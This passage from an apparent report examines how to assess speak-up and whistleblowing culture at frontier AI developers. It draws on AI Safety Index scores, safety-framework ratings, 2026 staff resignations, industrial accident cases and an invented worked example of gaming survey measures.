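The second indicator covers the most behaviour beyond whistleblowing. It could include a researcher who questions a launch date or argues that a test is too easy, even if nobody has broken a rule. But a company could allow staff to object and never receive an objection, so an assessor would still need to know how often staff objected and what happened next.

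Of the six kinds of safety citizenship described earlier, the seven indicators cover only voice and some whistleblowing. None covers helping a colleague make a run safer or building a safeguard nobody assigned, partly because Measure 8.3 is mainly about people with assigned responsibility for managing systemic risk. The wording on retaliation protects people who publish information or give it to the authorities, but it doesn't clearly protect an engineer whose manager sidelines them for objecting in a meeting.

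The indicators are only examples, joined by "and/or", so a company does not have to meet them all. The Commission also sets no threshold for "comfortable" or "actively used". As the hospital studies showed, a high number of reports is weak evidence of an open culture, even when the number is precise.

Outsiders can check very little of this. A company might put its whistleblower policy on its website, but Measure 8.3 does not require it to publish survey results or the number of reports. Signatories must keep evidence that they follow the code and give it to the Commission's AI Office on request. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) gives 2 August 2026 as the start date for the Commission's enforcement powers. The AI Office is therefore much better placed than a journalist to ask for a survey's wording, response rate and results, or for a list of the launch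 decisions that staff challenged.

### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology, also rates AI companies. For the summer edition of its *AI Safety Index* (2026), a panel of seven experts graded nine companies in six areas. The grades are based on evidence up to 3 June, before the Hugging Face break-in and the resignations that followed.

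The governance area has four indicators, one on the company's legal structure and three on whistleblowing. Anthropic received a B in this area, OpenAI a C, Google DeepMind a C−, Meta a D+ and Alibaba Cloud a D−. The other four companies (xAI, Z.ai, DeepSeek and Mistral) each received an F. Reviewers chose their own weights for the indicators, and the institute keeps their individual grades confidential, so readers can't work out how much whistleblowing contributed to a grade.

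The first whistleblowing indicator measures how much of a company's whistleblowing policy outsiders can read. Anthropic and OpenAI had public policies, while Google DeepMind and xAI did not. Meta's code of conduct referred to a policy that the public could not access. To reach the top level, a company would also have to publish the number and topics of reports, what it did about them, and evidence of whether staff know and trust the system. The index records no company that did so.

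The second indicator is a score for the quality of the policy, based on 29 items rated from 0 to 10. The items fall into five groups: reporting channels, protection of whistleblowers, investigations, governance of the system, and provisions specific to AI. Anthropic scored 5.7 overall, Google 5.6, OpenAI 5.4, Meta 4.7 and xAI 1.0. Alibaba and Mistral each scored 0.5, and DeepSeek and Z.ai each scored 0.

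The order of the top three means very little. The overall scores match an average of the five group scores, so each of the four AI-specific items counts twice as much as each of the eight items on reporting channels. If all 29 items counted equally, Google and Anthropic would both score about 5.9 and OpenAI 5.8. The institute also seems to have made a small error in Google's score. It lists 10 for each of Google's four AI-specific items but 9 for the group. Correcting that would raise Google's overall score to about 5.8 and put it first.

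Missing information counts as zero, which affects the results more. OpenAI, Google and Meta all received 0 for a system that lets investigators exchange messages with an anonymous reporter. California's SB 53, which almost certainly covers all three, requires companies to give monthly updates to people who use their internal reporting channels. Either the companies were failing to meet that requirement or, more likely, they had not described their systems in enough detail.

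The score therefore depends partly on how much a company tells the institute. Google's score comes from its answers to the institute's questionnaire, and Meta's from its answers and its public harassment policy. Z.ai returned the questionnaire but skipped the section on whistleblowing. xAI didn't return it, so the institute used xAI's answers from the previous edition. The institute acknowledges that it can't verify companies' claims and has to assume that official reports are truthful.

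#### The zero for effectiveness

All nine companies received 0 for measuring the effectiveness of their whistleblowing systems. To score points, a company would have to regularly track outcomes, the speed of investigations, appeals, the share of anonymous reports, retaliation and reporters' satisfaction. A zero could mean that a company collects none of this data or that it keeps the data private. An outsider can't tell which, though the two are very different for staff.

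All nine also received 0 on four other items: watching for retaliation for at least a year after an investigation, having a policy on how long to keep records, keeping a secure record of each case, and having an independent party certify the system. Most of these items concern whether the system works in practice, while the best scores are for what a policy promises. For instance, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta all received 10 for listing prohibited forms of retaliation.

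Publishing results is feasible. AIWI cites a 2024 study of 70 Dutch companies, 54 per cent of which published statistics on whistleblowing cases. It also cites a George Washington University study of nearly two million internal reports at more than 1,000 listed US companies, which found that companies with more reports had fewer and smaller government fines and material lawsuits. This is only a correlation, and fines are a poor stand-in for AI accidents, but it is a reason not to treat many reports as a bad sign. AIWI supported the institute's research on whistleblowing policies, so the two organisations are not fully independent sources.

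#### The 70 per cent test

The third indicator is the company's reporting culture and track record. In its notes on best practice, the institute suggests that a company should have at least one anonymised survey in which 70 per cent or more of staff agree with the statement "I can raise safety concerns without fear", no credible cases of retaliation in the past 24 months, and few public leaks. The index's track-record entries list no such survey at any of the nine companies, so the 70 per cent figure is a suggested standard that nobody has yet applied.

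A company could pass this test without being safe. Suppose it has 1,000 staff, including 30 who run evaluations of dangerous capabilities. If everyone except those 30 feels able to speak up, 97 per cent agree and the company passes easily, even though the people likely to see the most serious hazards are afraid to speak. A low response rate would also leave the true share uncertain.

Resignations can also improve the result. If 65 of 100 employees feel able to speak, the company fails. If ten of the other 35 then resign and nobody replaces them, the share rises to 65 of 90, or 72 per cent, and the company passes although nothing has improved for those who stayed. An assessor should therefore ask recent leavers the same question and compare their answers with current employees' answers.

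The wording "at least one" would let a company run several surveys and publish only the most favourable result. It would be better to fix the question and date in advance, publish the response rate, and report separately on staff who work closely with models, if there are enough of them to keep their answers anonymous. The question suggested earlier, about the last concern each person noticed, would also measure behaviour more directly.

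#### What the track records contain

The track record is the only one of the three indicators based on what companies have done, but it mixes very different cases. One of Google's recent entries concerns an AI engineer who says the company unfairly dismissed him after he protested against its military work for Israel. Google disputes his account. The other two concern a manager's sexual conduct, where a judge dismissed the claims, and a supervisor's alleged intoxication at work. These two may be informative about how Google treats complaints in general, but hardly about AI safety. A company as large as Google will also have more employment disputes than a small one even if it treats people equally well.

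According to OpenAI's entry, the company fired an executive in January 2026, citing sexual discrimination, after she opposed a planned erotica feature in ChatGPT. The order of events is compatible with either retaliation or an unrelated dismissal. To tell which it was, an outsider would need to know when the discrimination complaint arose, who decided to fire her, and how OpenAI had treated similar complaints against people who had not opposed a product.

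Meta is the clearest case of a company whose record conflicts with its policy. It scored 4.7 for policy quality, but it has enforced a non-disparagement agreement against Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former policy director who wrote a critical memoir. An arbitration ruling bars her from promoting the book and exposes her to a $50,000 fine for each breach. Her case isn't about AI safety, but staff deciding whether to speak may learn more from it than from the company's code of conduct. The Future of Life Institute concludes that Meta's suppression of dissent undermines its reasonable policy scores.

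DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral have no publicly recorded whistleblowing or retaliation cases. The panel still gave all three an F for governance, so it evidently did not treat the absence of cases as proof of good governance. But the call for few leaks and no credible retaliation cases could reward companies whose staff are too afraid to talk. The institute warns that its focus on documented practices may undervalue safety culture.

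### A rating of safety frameworks

A second rating puts the companies in a very different order. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scores 12 companies' published frameworks on 65 criteria, one of which is speak-up culture. A framework scores well on this criterion if it sets out clear whistleblowing procedures and commits the company to a culture of speaking up about non-compliance.

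Five companies appear in both ratings:

| Company | AI Safety Index: policy quality, out of 10 | Stelling and colleagues: speak-up culture |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 5.7 | 90% |
| Google (Google DeepMind) | 5.6 | 0% |
| OpenAI | 5.4 | 25% |
| Meta | 4.7 | 0% |
| xAI | 1.0 | 75% |

The correlation between the two columns is about −0.4. Five companies are far too few to conclude much from that, but the scores clearly aren't interchangeable, mainly because the researchers read different documents. Stelling and colleagues considered only the safety framework, while the Future of Life Institute also used separate policies, codes of conduct and questionnaire answers. OpenAI's framework scored only 25 per cent, partly because it doesn't rule out retaliation, although OpenAI's separate whistleblowing policy does. xAI did well because it promises in its framework to protect whistleblowers, including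 those who warn government agencies about imminent threats to public safety.

Neither team observed whether anybody spoke up. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that companies may not keep their commitments, and give the example of xAI, which released its Grok 4 model without the safety documentation its framework had promised. They also assessed an older version of Anthropic's framework than the one in force when the index came out. SaferAI, where the researchers worked, had helped write the framework of G42, which shares the top speak-up score with Anthropic.

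The criterion covers only part of discretionary behaviour. Reporting a breach of the framework could count under it, but arguing that the framework overlooks a danger does not clearly fit. Two other criteria come closer. One assesses whether the company has designated people who can challenge management on risk, and seven of the 12 companies scored 10 per cent or less on it. The other covers risk culture more broadly, and the chip maker NVIDIA led on it with 75 per cent, partly because its framework describes interviewing engineering teams to find early signs of risk. Such interviews could bring out concerns that do not amount to whistleblowing.

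Speak-up culture also has almost no effect on a company's total score. Risk governance makes up a quarter of the total, culture a tenth of that, and speak-up culture a third of culture:

0.25 × 0.10 × 0.33 ≈ 0.8 per cent

A company that went from 0 to 100 per cent on speaking up would raise its overall score by less than one percentage point. The score on that criterion alone is therefore a better measure of speaking up than the total.

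### Resignations and protest in 2026

Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned publicly in September 2026 and accused Anthropic and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives". According to a New York Times report reprinted in The Irish Times, one colleague wrote in a group chat that Coxon had said what they had all been saying, and another wrote that he had taken the group chat public.

These remarks suggest that people at Anthropic talked freely to one another, but not that they told anyone who could act. A concern shared only with colleagues who have no power over the decision is still safety silence. But six people told the newspaper that AI workers were now urging top executives to pause development. The newspaper's report draws on about a dozen employees across several companies who were willing to talk to a journalist, so it can't show how common any of this was.

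Coxon's account does not establish how well Anthropic's channels worked. He described his decision as mostly a gradual emotional process, and said that incidents such as the Hugging Face break-in had increased his worry that models were developing faster than companies could control them. His disagreement was about the direction of the whole industry, and executives at Anthropic already knew the argument, so a better reporting channel might not have changed his mind. His resignation also provides little evidence about whether an engineer at Anthropic would mention a leaky sandbox.

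David Robinson's criticism is more specific. He had spent over three years at OpenAI, where he helped draft its Preparedness Framework and oversaw safety reports for 12 frontier model launches. In early October he published an essay in The Atlantic titled "I Quit OpenAI Because Its Culture Is Broken". Financial Express reported that he described OpenAI as sprinting from one launch to the next without enough care, and wrote that frontier developers should run more like nuclear plants or busy airports. His work on the safety reports put him in a good position to judge how carefully OpenAI worked. But his essay is one person's account, and the passages Financial Express quoted are more about the pace of work than about whether staff could object to it.

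OpenAI replied that it keeps its models within what it can safely manage, and that it pauses training or holds models back when it needs to slow down. That addresses Robinson's conclusion but not the culture he described. OpenAI could support its reply by naming launches it has delayed and saying whether employees' objections contributed.

Anthropic's response to Coxon was less direct. The Irish Times quotes no company statement about him, but Dario Amodei, the chief executive, published a 3,800-word essay that Saturday calling for slower progress in AI capabilities. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, had told staff at a meeting the same week that the company was willing to slow down alongside its rivals. Both men acknowledged the concern, but agreeing in public is easier than changing a schedule. Staff had been discussing the problem since July, so either months of internal argument or a week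 of publicity may have persuaded the leaders.

Several people criticised the industry without leaving their jobs. Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, put the chance that AI could kill all humans within the next decade at more than 10 per cent. Julie Steele, a safety researcher at OpenAI, said companies needed to slow down. Andreas Kirsch of Google DeepMind wrote that he worried AI would kill everyone. Outsiders have to be careful not to mistake an employee's view for the company's. Financial Express later attributed a warning of a more than 10 per cent chance to Anthropic itself, apparently referring to Hubinger's personal estimate.

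Pamela Mishkin, a former OpenAI employee, announced the Coalition of Concerned AI Staff two days after Coxon resigned. The coalition aims to create stronger safeguards and help workers hold companies to their safety commitments, and Mishkin encouraged people who stayed in their jobs to think about how to use their leverage. The announcement doesn't show how many current employees agreed that collective pressure was needed. Signatures on open letters can also be weak evidence of commitment. According to The Irish Times, some AI workers joked that they had lost count of the letters they had signed.

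Coxon's public post and Robinson's essay were both discretionary under the coding procedure set out earlier, because no rule or assignment required them. The safety reports Robinson oversaw were part of his job. A company's own count might miss the post and the essay, since the company would probably stop recording what people do once they resign.

### Freedom to speak or failed channels

Every outside signal has at least two plausible explanations, and the evidence that would separate them is mostly inside the company.

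| Signal | Healthy explanation | Unhealthy explanation | What would help to separate them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current staff criticise the company by name | They expect no punishment | Nobody listened inside | Whether they raised it internally first, and their later pay, role and access |
| Somebody resigns in protest | Managers considered the argument and disagreed | Managers ignored or punished the person | Dated messages and replies, and how colleagues with the same view fared |
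| Staff publish an open letter | They can organise openly | Individual objections had failed | The share of eligible staff who signed, how many did so anonymously, and the company's answer |
| Somebody leaks a document | One person bypassed a channel that works | Staff do not trust the channel | Whether anyone had already reported the matter, and how long the report stayed open |
| A former employee sues | It is an ordinary employment dispute | The company retaliated | The ruling, the order of events, and the treatment of similar employees |
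| Employee reviews praise the company | Staff find managers receptive | Managers encouraged favourable reviews | Sudden bursts of similar reviews, and results from an independent survey |
| Nobody complains in public | The company resolves concerns | Staff are afraid, bound by contracts or unaware of hazards | Internal reports per employee, exit agreements, and interviews with leavers |
| The company publishes a strong policy | The policy describes what happens | It was written to satisfy critics | The number of reports, response times and outcomes |

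Criticism from people who keep their jobs is generally better evidence of freedom to speak than a resignation, because the company still has power over them. Hubinger's post therefore counts in Anthropic's favour, and Steele's in OpenAI's. But well-known safety researchers may be harder to punish than junior engineers, and worrying about AI is nearly part of their job. It would be more informative if somebody on a product team criticised a particular launch and was still getting good assignments two years later.

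Employees also stay silent for reasons other than fear of their employer. Connor Leahy of ControlAI, a group that lobbies for AI regulation, told The Irish Times that people had long been scared of seeming too alarmist or extreme. If that was the main obstacle, so many people may have spoken out in September because it had become more respectable to do so, not because any one company was managed better or worse. Staff at several companies spoke up in the same week, which supports this explanation. To learn about a particular company, an outsider would have to compare how staff at different companies responded to the same event, allowing for the number of employees at each.

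People who leave can supply some of the missing evidence. An outsider can ask them whom they told, when, and what answer they got, and request dated messages. Suppose the outsider initially thinks a company's channels are equally likely to work or fail. Suppose also that 90 per cent of public critics from companies with failing channels would report getting no proper answer, and that 30 per cent from companies with working channels would say the same, because people who lose an argument often feel unheard. One such account raises the probability of failure from 50 to 75 per cent, and a second, independent account raises it to 90 per cent. If both people are describing the same meeting, the second account adds much less.

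That method doesn't work for a company with no public critics, so the outsider needs figures from the company. If a developer with 1,000 staff received 60 internal reports last year and can show that it dealt with most of them, the lack of public complaints probably reflects internal channels that work. If it received none, it is very unlikely that 1,000 people doing frontier research noticed nothing worth reporting, so the next step would be an independent survey. If the company refuses to give the number, its clean public record is very weak evidence that staff feel able to speak.

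## Combining the measures and checking them against accidents

When an organisation has a serious accident soon after a safety culture assessment, investigators examine the same workplace much more closely, and anyone can compare their findings with the assessment. The few comparisons that exist cast doubt on surveys, though they don't show that surveys are useless.

### Surveys that an accident contradicted

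In 2004 the Norwegian company Statoil lost control of a well beneath its Snorre A oil and gas platform, and the gas blowout nearly became a disaster. Wackers and Coeckelbergh (2008), in *Vulnerability and imagination in the Snorre A gas blowout and recovery*, blame a culture that tied safety-critical work to business performance, and credit the crew's imagination with saving the platform.

The platform's staff had taken a safety culture survey in 2003. Antonsen's *Assessing safety culture* compared its results with the reports of two investigations into the blowout. According to *‘Ladder’-based safety culture assessments inversely predict safety outcomes* (Boskeljon-Horst, Sillem and Dekker, 2022), the survey results contradicted the investigators' findings.

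The Snorre A survey used a five-point scale, and Boskeljon-Horst and her colleagues thought more detailed questions might do better. They tried this on a Dutch air force helicopter squadron. For each of 28 topics, staff chose which of five descriptions, listed in random order, best fitted their squadron. The descriptions ranged from a very immature safety culture to a very mature one. Thirty-one of the squadron's 76 members replied. A few weeks later, one of the squadron's helicopters hit a light post while taxiing.

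In the survey, the squadron had appeared open about mistakes. Half the respondents said that sharing them was standard practice. On another question, 48 per cent chose the statement that they had no problem putting their name on a safety report after an incident, and 29 per cent chose the statement that they always reported anything they considered a threat to safety. Yet the co-pilot saw the post and decided not to mention it because it seemed far enough away. The pilot saw it too and changed course without discussing it with the crew. People who honestly say they report every threat may still fail to recognise one, and questions about openness don't measure that.

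The survey did contain one warning. On one question, 39 per cent of respondents chose the description in which nothing changes after a safety report, and the investigators found that a similar accident had happened three years earlier. The claim that such assessments "inversely predict" outcomes is therefore too strong. It also rests on only one accident and on the researchers' own matching of findings to survey topics.

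Judging surveys by starting from accidents also makes them look worse than they are. Suppose 80 of 100 units have a mature culture and a 1 per cent chance of an accident each year, while the other 20 have a 4 per cent chance. The expected number of accidents is 0.8 a year in each group, so half of the expected accidents are in mature units, even though the survey correctly identified a fourfold difference in risk. Key and colleagues report that the links between a positive safety culture and outcomes such as accident rates have been stable across industries and countries. These links are averages, so they can hold even if a survey is badly wrong about one platform.

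Investigations aren't a perfect standard either. Antonsen trusted them more because an organisation has a strong motive to find out why an accident happened. But investigators work with hindsight, and *Culture as a tool and stumbling block for learning* (2015) argues that blaming "culture" can end the search for causes too early.

### Deepwater Horizon

On 20 April 2010 an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig in the Gulf of Mexico killed 11 people. The rig's owner, Transocean, had commissioned a review of its safety culture months earlier, after four fatal incidents. The law firm Parker Waichman LLP, summarising a New York Times report, says two inspectors from Lloyd's Register visited the rig from 12 to 16 March and held focus groups and interviews with at least 40 Transocean workers.

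Published accounts of the results differ. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Drilling Rig Explosion and Fire at the Macondo Well* (2016) quotes a summary that called the rig "relatively strong" in many core aspects of safety management. According to the summary, almost everyone felt able to raise concerns and expected action on problems that could be fixed on the rig. But The Bulletin's *Workers on doomed rig voiced concern on safety* (2010) reported that many workers worried about safety practices and feared reprisals if they reported mistakes. The Board does not name Lloyd's Register, but the client and dates suggest that both accounts describe the same review.

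Both could be accurate. The summary also said that workers felt they had little influence at divisional or corporate level, so they may have trusted their supervisors but not head office. SHP's *Blame culture prominent on Transocean rigs* reported that Britain's safety regulator had inspected four Transocean rigs in the North Sea in 2009 and found a culture of "discipline, blame and zero tolerance", which the favourable summary alone would not have shown.

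The most important omission was process safety, which means preventing blowouts, fires and similar disasters. The crew felt good about safety, but they judged it by how many injuries caused lost working time. They also considered their planning process sound, but the Board found that Transocean had not properly implemented its planning and risk management processes at the well. Of the 126 people aboard on the day of the explosion, 47 worked for other companies, so interviews with Transocean staff could not show what those 47 thought.

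An AI developer could repeat the mistake by asking whether staff feel safe raising "concerns" without specifying what kind. Employees who readily report a bullying manager might never mention a containment flaw in a sandbox. In *Assessing safety culture*, Wright, Canham and Watson (2017) explore the case for defining the area of safety before assessing it.

BP, which was in charge of the well, had received a more accurate assessment. After an explosion at its Texas City refinery in 2005, an independent panel combined a survey with interviews and concluded that BP emphasised personal safety over process safety at its US refineries. The Board found the same imbalance at the well five years later. After the 2010 explosion, BP commissioned another assessment, which concluded that BP had created "a well elaborated safety culture". The assessor cited BP's programmes and policies but did not check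 whether staff had followed the risk policies at the well.

### Boeing

Congress ordered a review of Boeing in 2020, after two fatal crashes of the 737 MAX. Koenig (2024) reported that the expert panel found a "disconnect" between senior management and workers over safety culture. The *Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA) for Transport Airplanes Expert Panel Review Report*, from the US aviation regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), draws on more than 4,000 pages of company documents, seven surveys by Boeing and its unions, and over 250 interviews with Boeing and FAA staff.

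The FAA had accepted Boeing's safety management system in 2020 as meeting the intent of its standards. The panel agreed that the written procedures reflected those standards, but found that they changed constantly and confused employees. Boeing had opened a "Speak Up" portal in 2019, yet interviewees questioned whether the company's reporting systems would protect them from retaliation. Checking only that the procedures and the portal existed would have missed both problems.

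The panel's method had gaps. Some interviewees said Boeing's lawyers had briefed them beforehand, which may have affected their answers. Confidentiality agreements prevented the experts from using assistants or publishing proprietary information, so outsiders can't check much of the evidence. The panel relied mainly on what people said and wrote and did not investigate particular accidents.

The FAA panel's review of Boeing is evidence that several sources together can reveal what a check of documents misses. It is weaker evidence that such a review can predict an accident. *FAA Panel Review Indicates Gaps in 'Boeing's Safety Journey'* (AviationPros, 2024) notes that the review was already under way when a door plug came off a 737 MAX 9 in flight on 5 January 2024. But the report came out seven weeks later, and the panel acknowledges that public quality problems during its work amplified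 its concerns.

### What happens when a measure becomes a target

A measure becomes less informative when people have a reason other than safety to improve it. Suppose 80 per cent of companies with a healthy culture receive many internal reports, compared with 20 per cent of other companies. If we think a company is equally likely to be in either group before seeing its count, a high count raises the probability that it is healthy from 50 to 80 per cent. Now suppose every company pays managers for each report, and the shares rise to 90 and 80 per cent. A high count then raises the probability only to about 53 per cent.

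The simplest way to game a count of safety reports is to file trivial ones. If a developer receives 40 reports in one quarter and 120 in the next, but the number of serious ones falls from 10 to 8, staff are probably filing more reports without catching more hazards. A burst of reports just before a bonus deadline is another sign. The developer can address this by dropping any quota on reports and having outsiders rate a random sample for seriousness without knowing which team sent each one. It should still welcome small concerns, since some turn out to matter.

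Coached answers are harder to detect. Possible signs are interviewees using the same unusual phrases, or a team's opinion scores jumping while its members' accounts of their latest concern stay the same. An assessor can choose interviewees at random, ask whether anyone briefed them, and request the briefing material. Varying the questions also makes coaching harder. The National Academies' *Emerging Hazards in Commercial Aviation* (2024) describes a survey of the FAA's safety office in which each person received a random 20 of more than 80 questions. This was meant to improve the response rate, but it would also have made it difficult for a manager to rehearse the answers with staff.

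Third, people may volunteer because they feel they have to, which management researchers call citizenship pressure. If a promotion committee counts safety projects, an engineer may start one to protect their career rather than to act on a shared value. Two signs of this pressure are that volunteering peaks before promotion decisions and falls straight afterwards, and that people say privately they could not have refused. The company should keep counts of safety projects out of individual reviews and make recurring voluntary work an assigned duty with time set aside for it. The assessor can also ask, "What would have happened if you had said no?"

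### Whether anyone can engineer a culture

Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026), in *Unsafe at any AUC*, make the more basic objection that a safety culture "is not an instrument to be deployed". They draw on the sociologist Susan Silbey, who criticised engineers for treating culture like an operating system that can be installed. They also argue that good scores for components, such as AUC, which measures how well a model performs on a test, do not make a whole system safe.

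In their account, culture influences which actions people consider possible and legitimate, but people still have to carry them out. A junior pilot may feel entitled to overrule a captain, but whether the override holds depends on whether the airline has already decided to accept a short-term loss to avoid a catastrophe. Before the space shuttle Challenger exploded in 1986, a few engineers repeatedly warned against launching in the cold. They would have scored high on a measure of safety voice, but pressure at NASA and its contractor kept their warnings from stopping the launch.

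The safety scholar James Reason, whose model of safety culture both Boeing and the expert panel used, disagrees with Kroll and colleagues less than he first seems to. Reason wrote that people can "socially engineer" a safety culture by building its components and assembling them, but he also thought that it emerges gradually from practical measures. Boeing adopted his five components, and the panel still found their implementation inadequate and confusing, as Kroll and colleagues would expect.

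Their evidence comes largely from disasters, so it can't show how often deliberate efforts to improve a culture succeed. They also accept that some team training substantially improves safety by helping people overcome hierarchy. They reject the framing of risk from hypothetical future AI. Many staff at frontier developers would dispute that, but the argument about culture doesn't depend on it.

If they are right, a culture score can't certify that a company is safe, and raising the score is the wrong goal. Measurement can still show where practice differs from policy. It can also show whether concerns change decisions, which on this view matters more than whether people feel free to voice them. Kroll and colleagues describe a precedent in site reliability engineering, the discipline of keeping large online services running. Leaders agree beforehand how much failure they will tolerate, and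 a service that exceeds the limit can have its next launch delayed. They can override the rule, but the process is deliberately burdensome and requires a written review.

An AI developer could set a rule in advance that a test run stops if agents communicate without approval. At OpenAI in June 2026, on-call staff advised that a run did not have to stop, and such a rule would have left them no discretion over this. An assessor could count how often the rule applied, how often the run stopped, and how often an executive overrode the rule.

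The National Academies are similarly cautious about surveys, which they say capture culture only at a surface level and at one moment. They consider the numbers the least important part of an assessment and say the main benefit is the conversations that follow.

### A procedure for combining the evidence

The assessor should first write down what each measure would show under a healthy and an unhealthy culture, and leave a dated copy with someone outside the company. Otherwise it is too easy to explain any result afterwards. If reports rise, the company can say that staff trust the channel, and if they fall, it can say that there are fewer hazards. *Can a company measure its own Safety Culture?* (2016) describes how the risk-management firm DNV GL defined a "world class" culture before assessing its own. This is only a partial precedent, because a description of an unhealthy culture is just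 as necessary.

| Measure | Healthy culture | Unhealthy culture |
|---|---|---|
| Survey question on the latest concern | Most people told someone who could act, in every team | Many told nobody, especially in teams close to a launch |
| Reports compared with hazards that reviewers find | A steady or rising share, including serious hazards | A falling share, or mostly trivial reports |
| Planted flaws | Most people who notice one mention it | Many people notice one and say nothing |
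| Response to concerns | Some decisions change, and the reporter gets reasons | The reporter gets thanks and nothing else |
| Interviews with leavers | They raised concerns and got proper answers | They gave up raising concerns, or left because of them |

The table leaves out the raw number of reports because it is ambiguous. The assessor should also decide in advance which results would be too uncertain to interpret, such as those from a planted-flaw test in which only five people noticed anything.

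Next, the assessor compares teams and dates instead of calculating one score for the company. Deepwater Horizon's crew trusted managers on the rig but felt they had little influence higher up in the company, and an average would have hidden that difference. Comparing dates helps connect a change in the measures with possible causes, such as a new manager, a bonus scheme or a launch.

When measures disagree, somebody should interview the people who do the work. The FAA's safety office did something like this after its 2022 survey, which had a response rate of only 30 per cent. Staff saw the organisation as more passive and defensive than senior managers wanted it to be, so the office held focus groups. At an AI developer, the interviewer should come from outside the company and ask about particular occasions. Asking what happened after an employee mentioned a certain run will get more useful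 answers than asking why the team's score is low.

Outsiders should also have access to the raw data, including the questionnaire, the unedited reports and the results the company left out of its summary. The competing accounts of the Deepwater Horizon survey show that a summary can depend heavily on who writes it. The contract can protect employees' identities and trade secrets while letting the outsiders publish their conclusions and any disagreement with the company.

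Finally, the assessor should check the measures against what happens later. After a serious incident, someone who hasn't seen the earlier results can describe how the team handled warnings, and a second person can compare that description with what the measures predicted. They should do the same for some randomly chosen runs that went well. Without those runs, the assessor could not tell whether the measures distinguish safe work from unsafe work, which was also the problem with the helicopter study.

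### A worked case

In an invented example, an AI developer has 600 technical staff. An assessor uses the same measures in both halves of the year, but with different readers for the second planted flaw.

| Measure | January–June | July–December |
|---|---|---|
| Respondents who agree "I can raise safety concerns" | 70% | 84% |
| Reports to the internal channel | 60 | 36 |
| Readers who noticed the planted flaw | 24 of 40 | 25 of 40 |
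| Those who noticed and told someone who could act | 15 of 24 | 5 of 25 |

The company says its culture has improved and there are now fewer hazards to report. That fits the first two rows, but if the culture had improved, people who noticed a flaw should have been at least as willing to mention it as before, and a smaller share of them did. If their willingness had not changed, a drop this large would arise by chance less than 1 per cent of the time. The company's explanation can be right only if staff recognised the second flaw as a test and ignored it, which is possible because they had seen such a test before.

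A switch from written reports to conversations would not explain the planted-flaw results, because the test counts a conversation as telling someone. A decline in how observant staff were would not explain them either, because the share who noticed the flaw barely changed.

Three other explanations fit every row. Staff may have become afraid and learned to give the answers managers want. They may have become complacent, sincerely believing that they can speak up but assuming someone else will catch the problem. Or the most outspoken people may have left.

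The assessor then separates the 200 people in launch teams from everyone else. In the launch teams, agreement rose from 64 to 92 per cent while reports fell from 30 to 8. Seven of the 12 people who noticed the first flaw mentioned it, but none of the 12 who noticed the second did. Elsewhere, agreement rose from 73 to 80 per cent and reports fell only from 30 to 28. Eight of the 12 people who noticed the first flaw mentioned it, as did 5 of the 13 who noticed the second. In July the company had also started paying launch-team managers a bonus if their team's survey score passed 90 per cent.

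This makes coached answers more likely, and a company-wide reaction to repeated tests less likely. Personnel records show that three people who had filed 18 of the launch teams' 30 reports left in July, so their departure could explain most of the fall in reports. It can't easily explain the drop in people mentioning planted flaws. Even if all three were among the seven who mentioned the first flaw, excluding them leaves four of nine people who spoke up before July and none of 12 afterwards, a difference that would occur by chance only about 2 per cent of the time.

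Fear and complacency remain the leading explanations, and fear may also have caused the departures. An outside interviewer should ask the three former employees why they left, and ask a random sample of launch-team staff whether anyone discussed the survey with them beforehand. The debriefing after the second flaw should already have recorded why 12 people said nothing. An answer such as "My manager would have been annoyed" suggests fear, while "I assumed the evaluation team had checked it" suggests complacency.

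Reviewers also need to count the hazards in the launch teams' logs. If they find 50 for the first half of the year and 13 for the second, the reporting rate stayed at about 60 per cent and the fall in reports is no cause for alarm. If they find 50 in both halves, the rate fell from 60 to 16 per cent.

The company can end the bonus without waiting for any of this. If scores then fall in the next survey while more people mention planted flaws, the bonus probably produced the 92 per cent.
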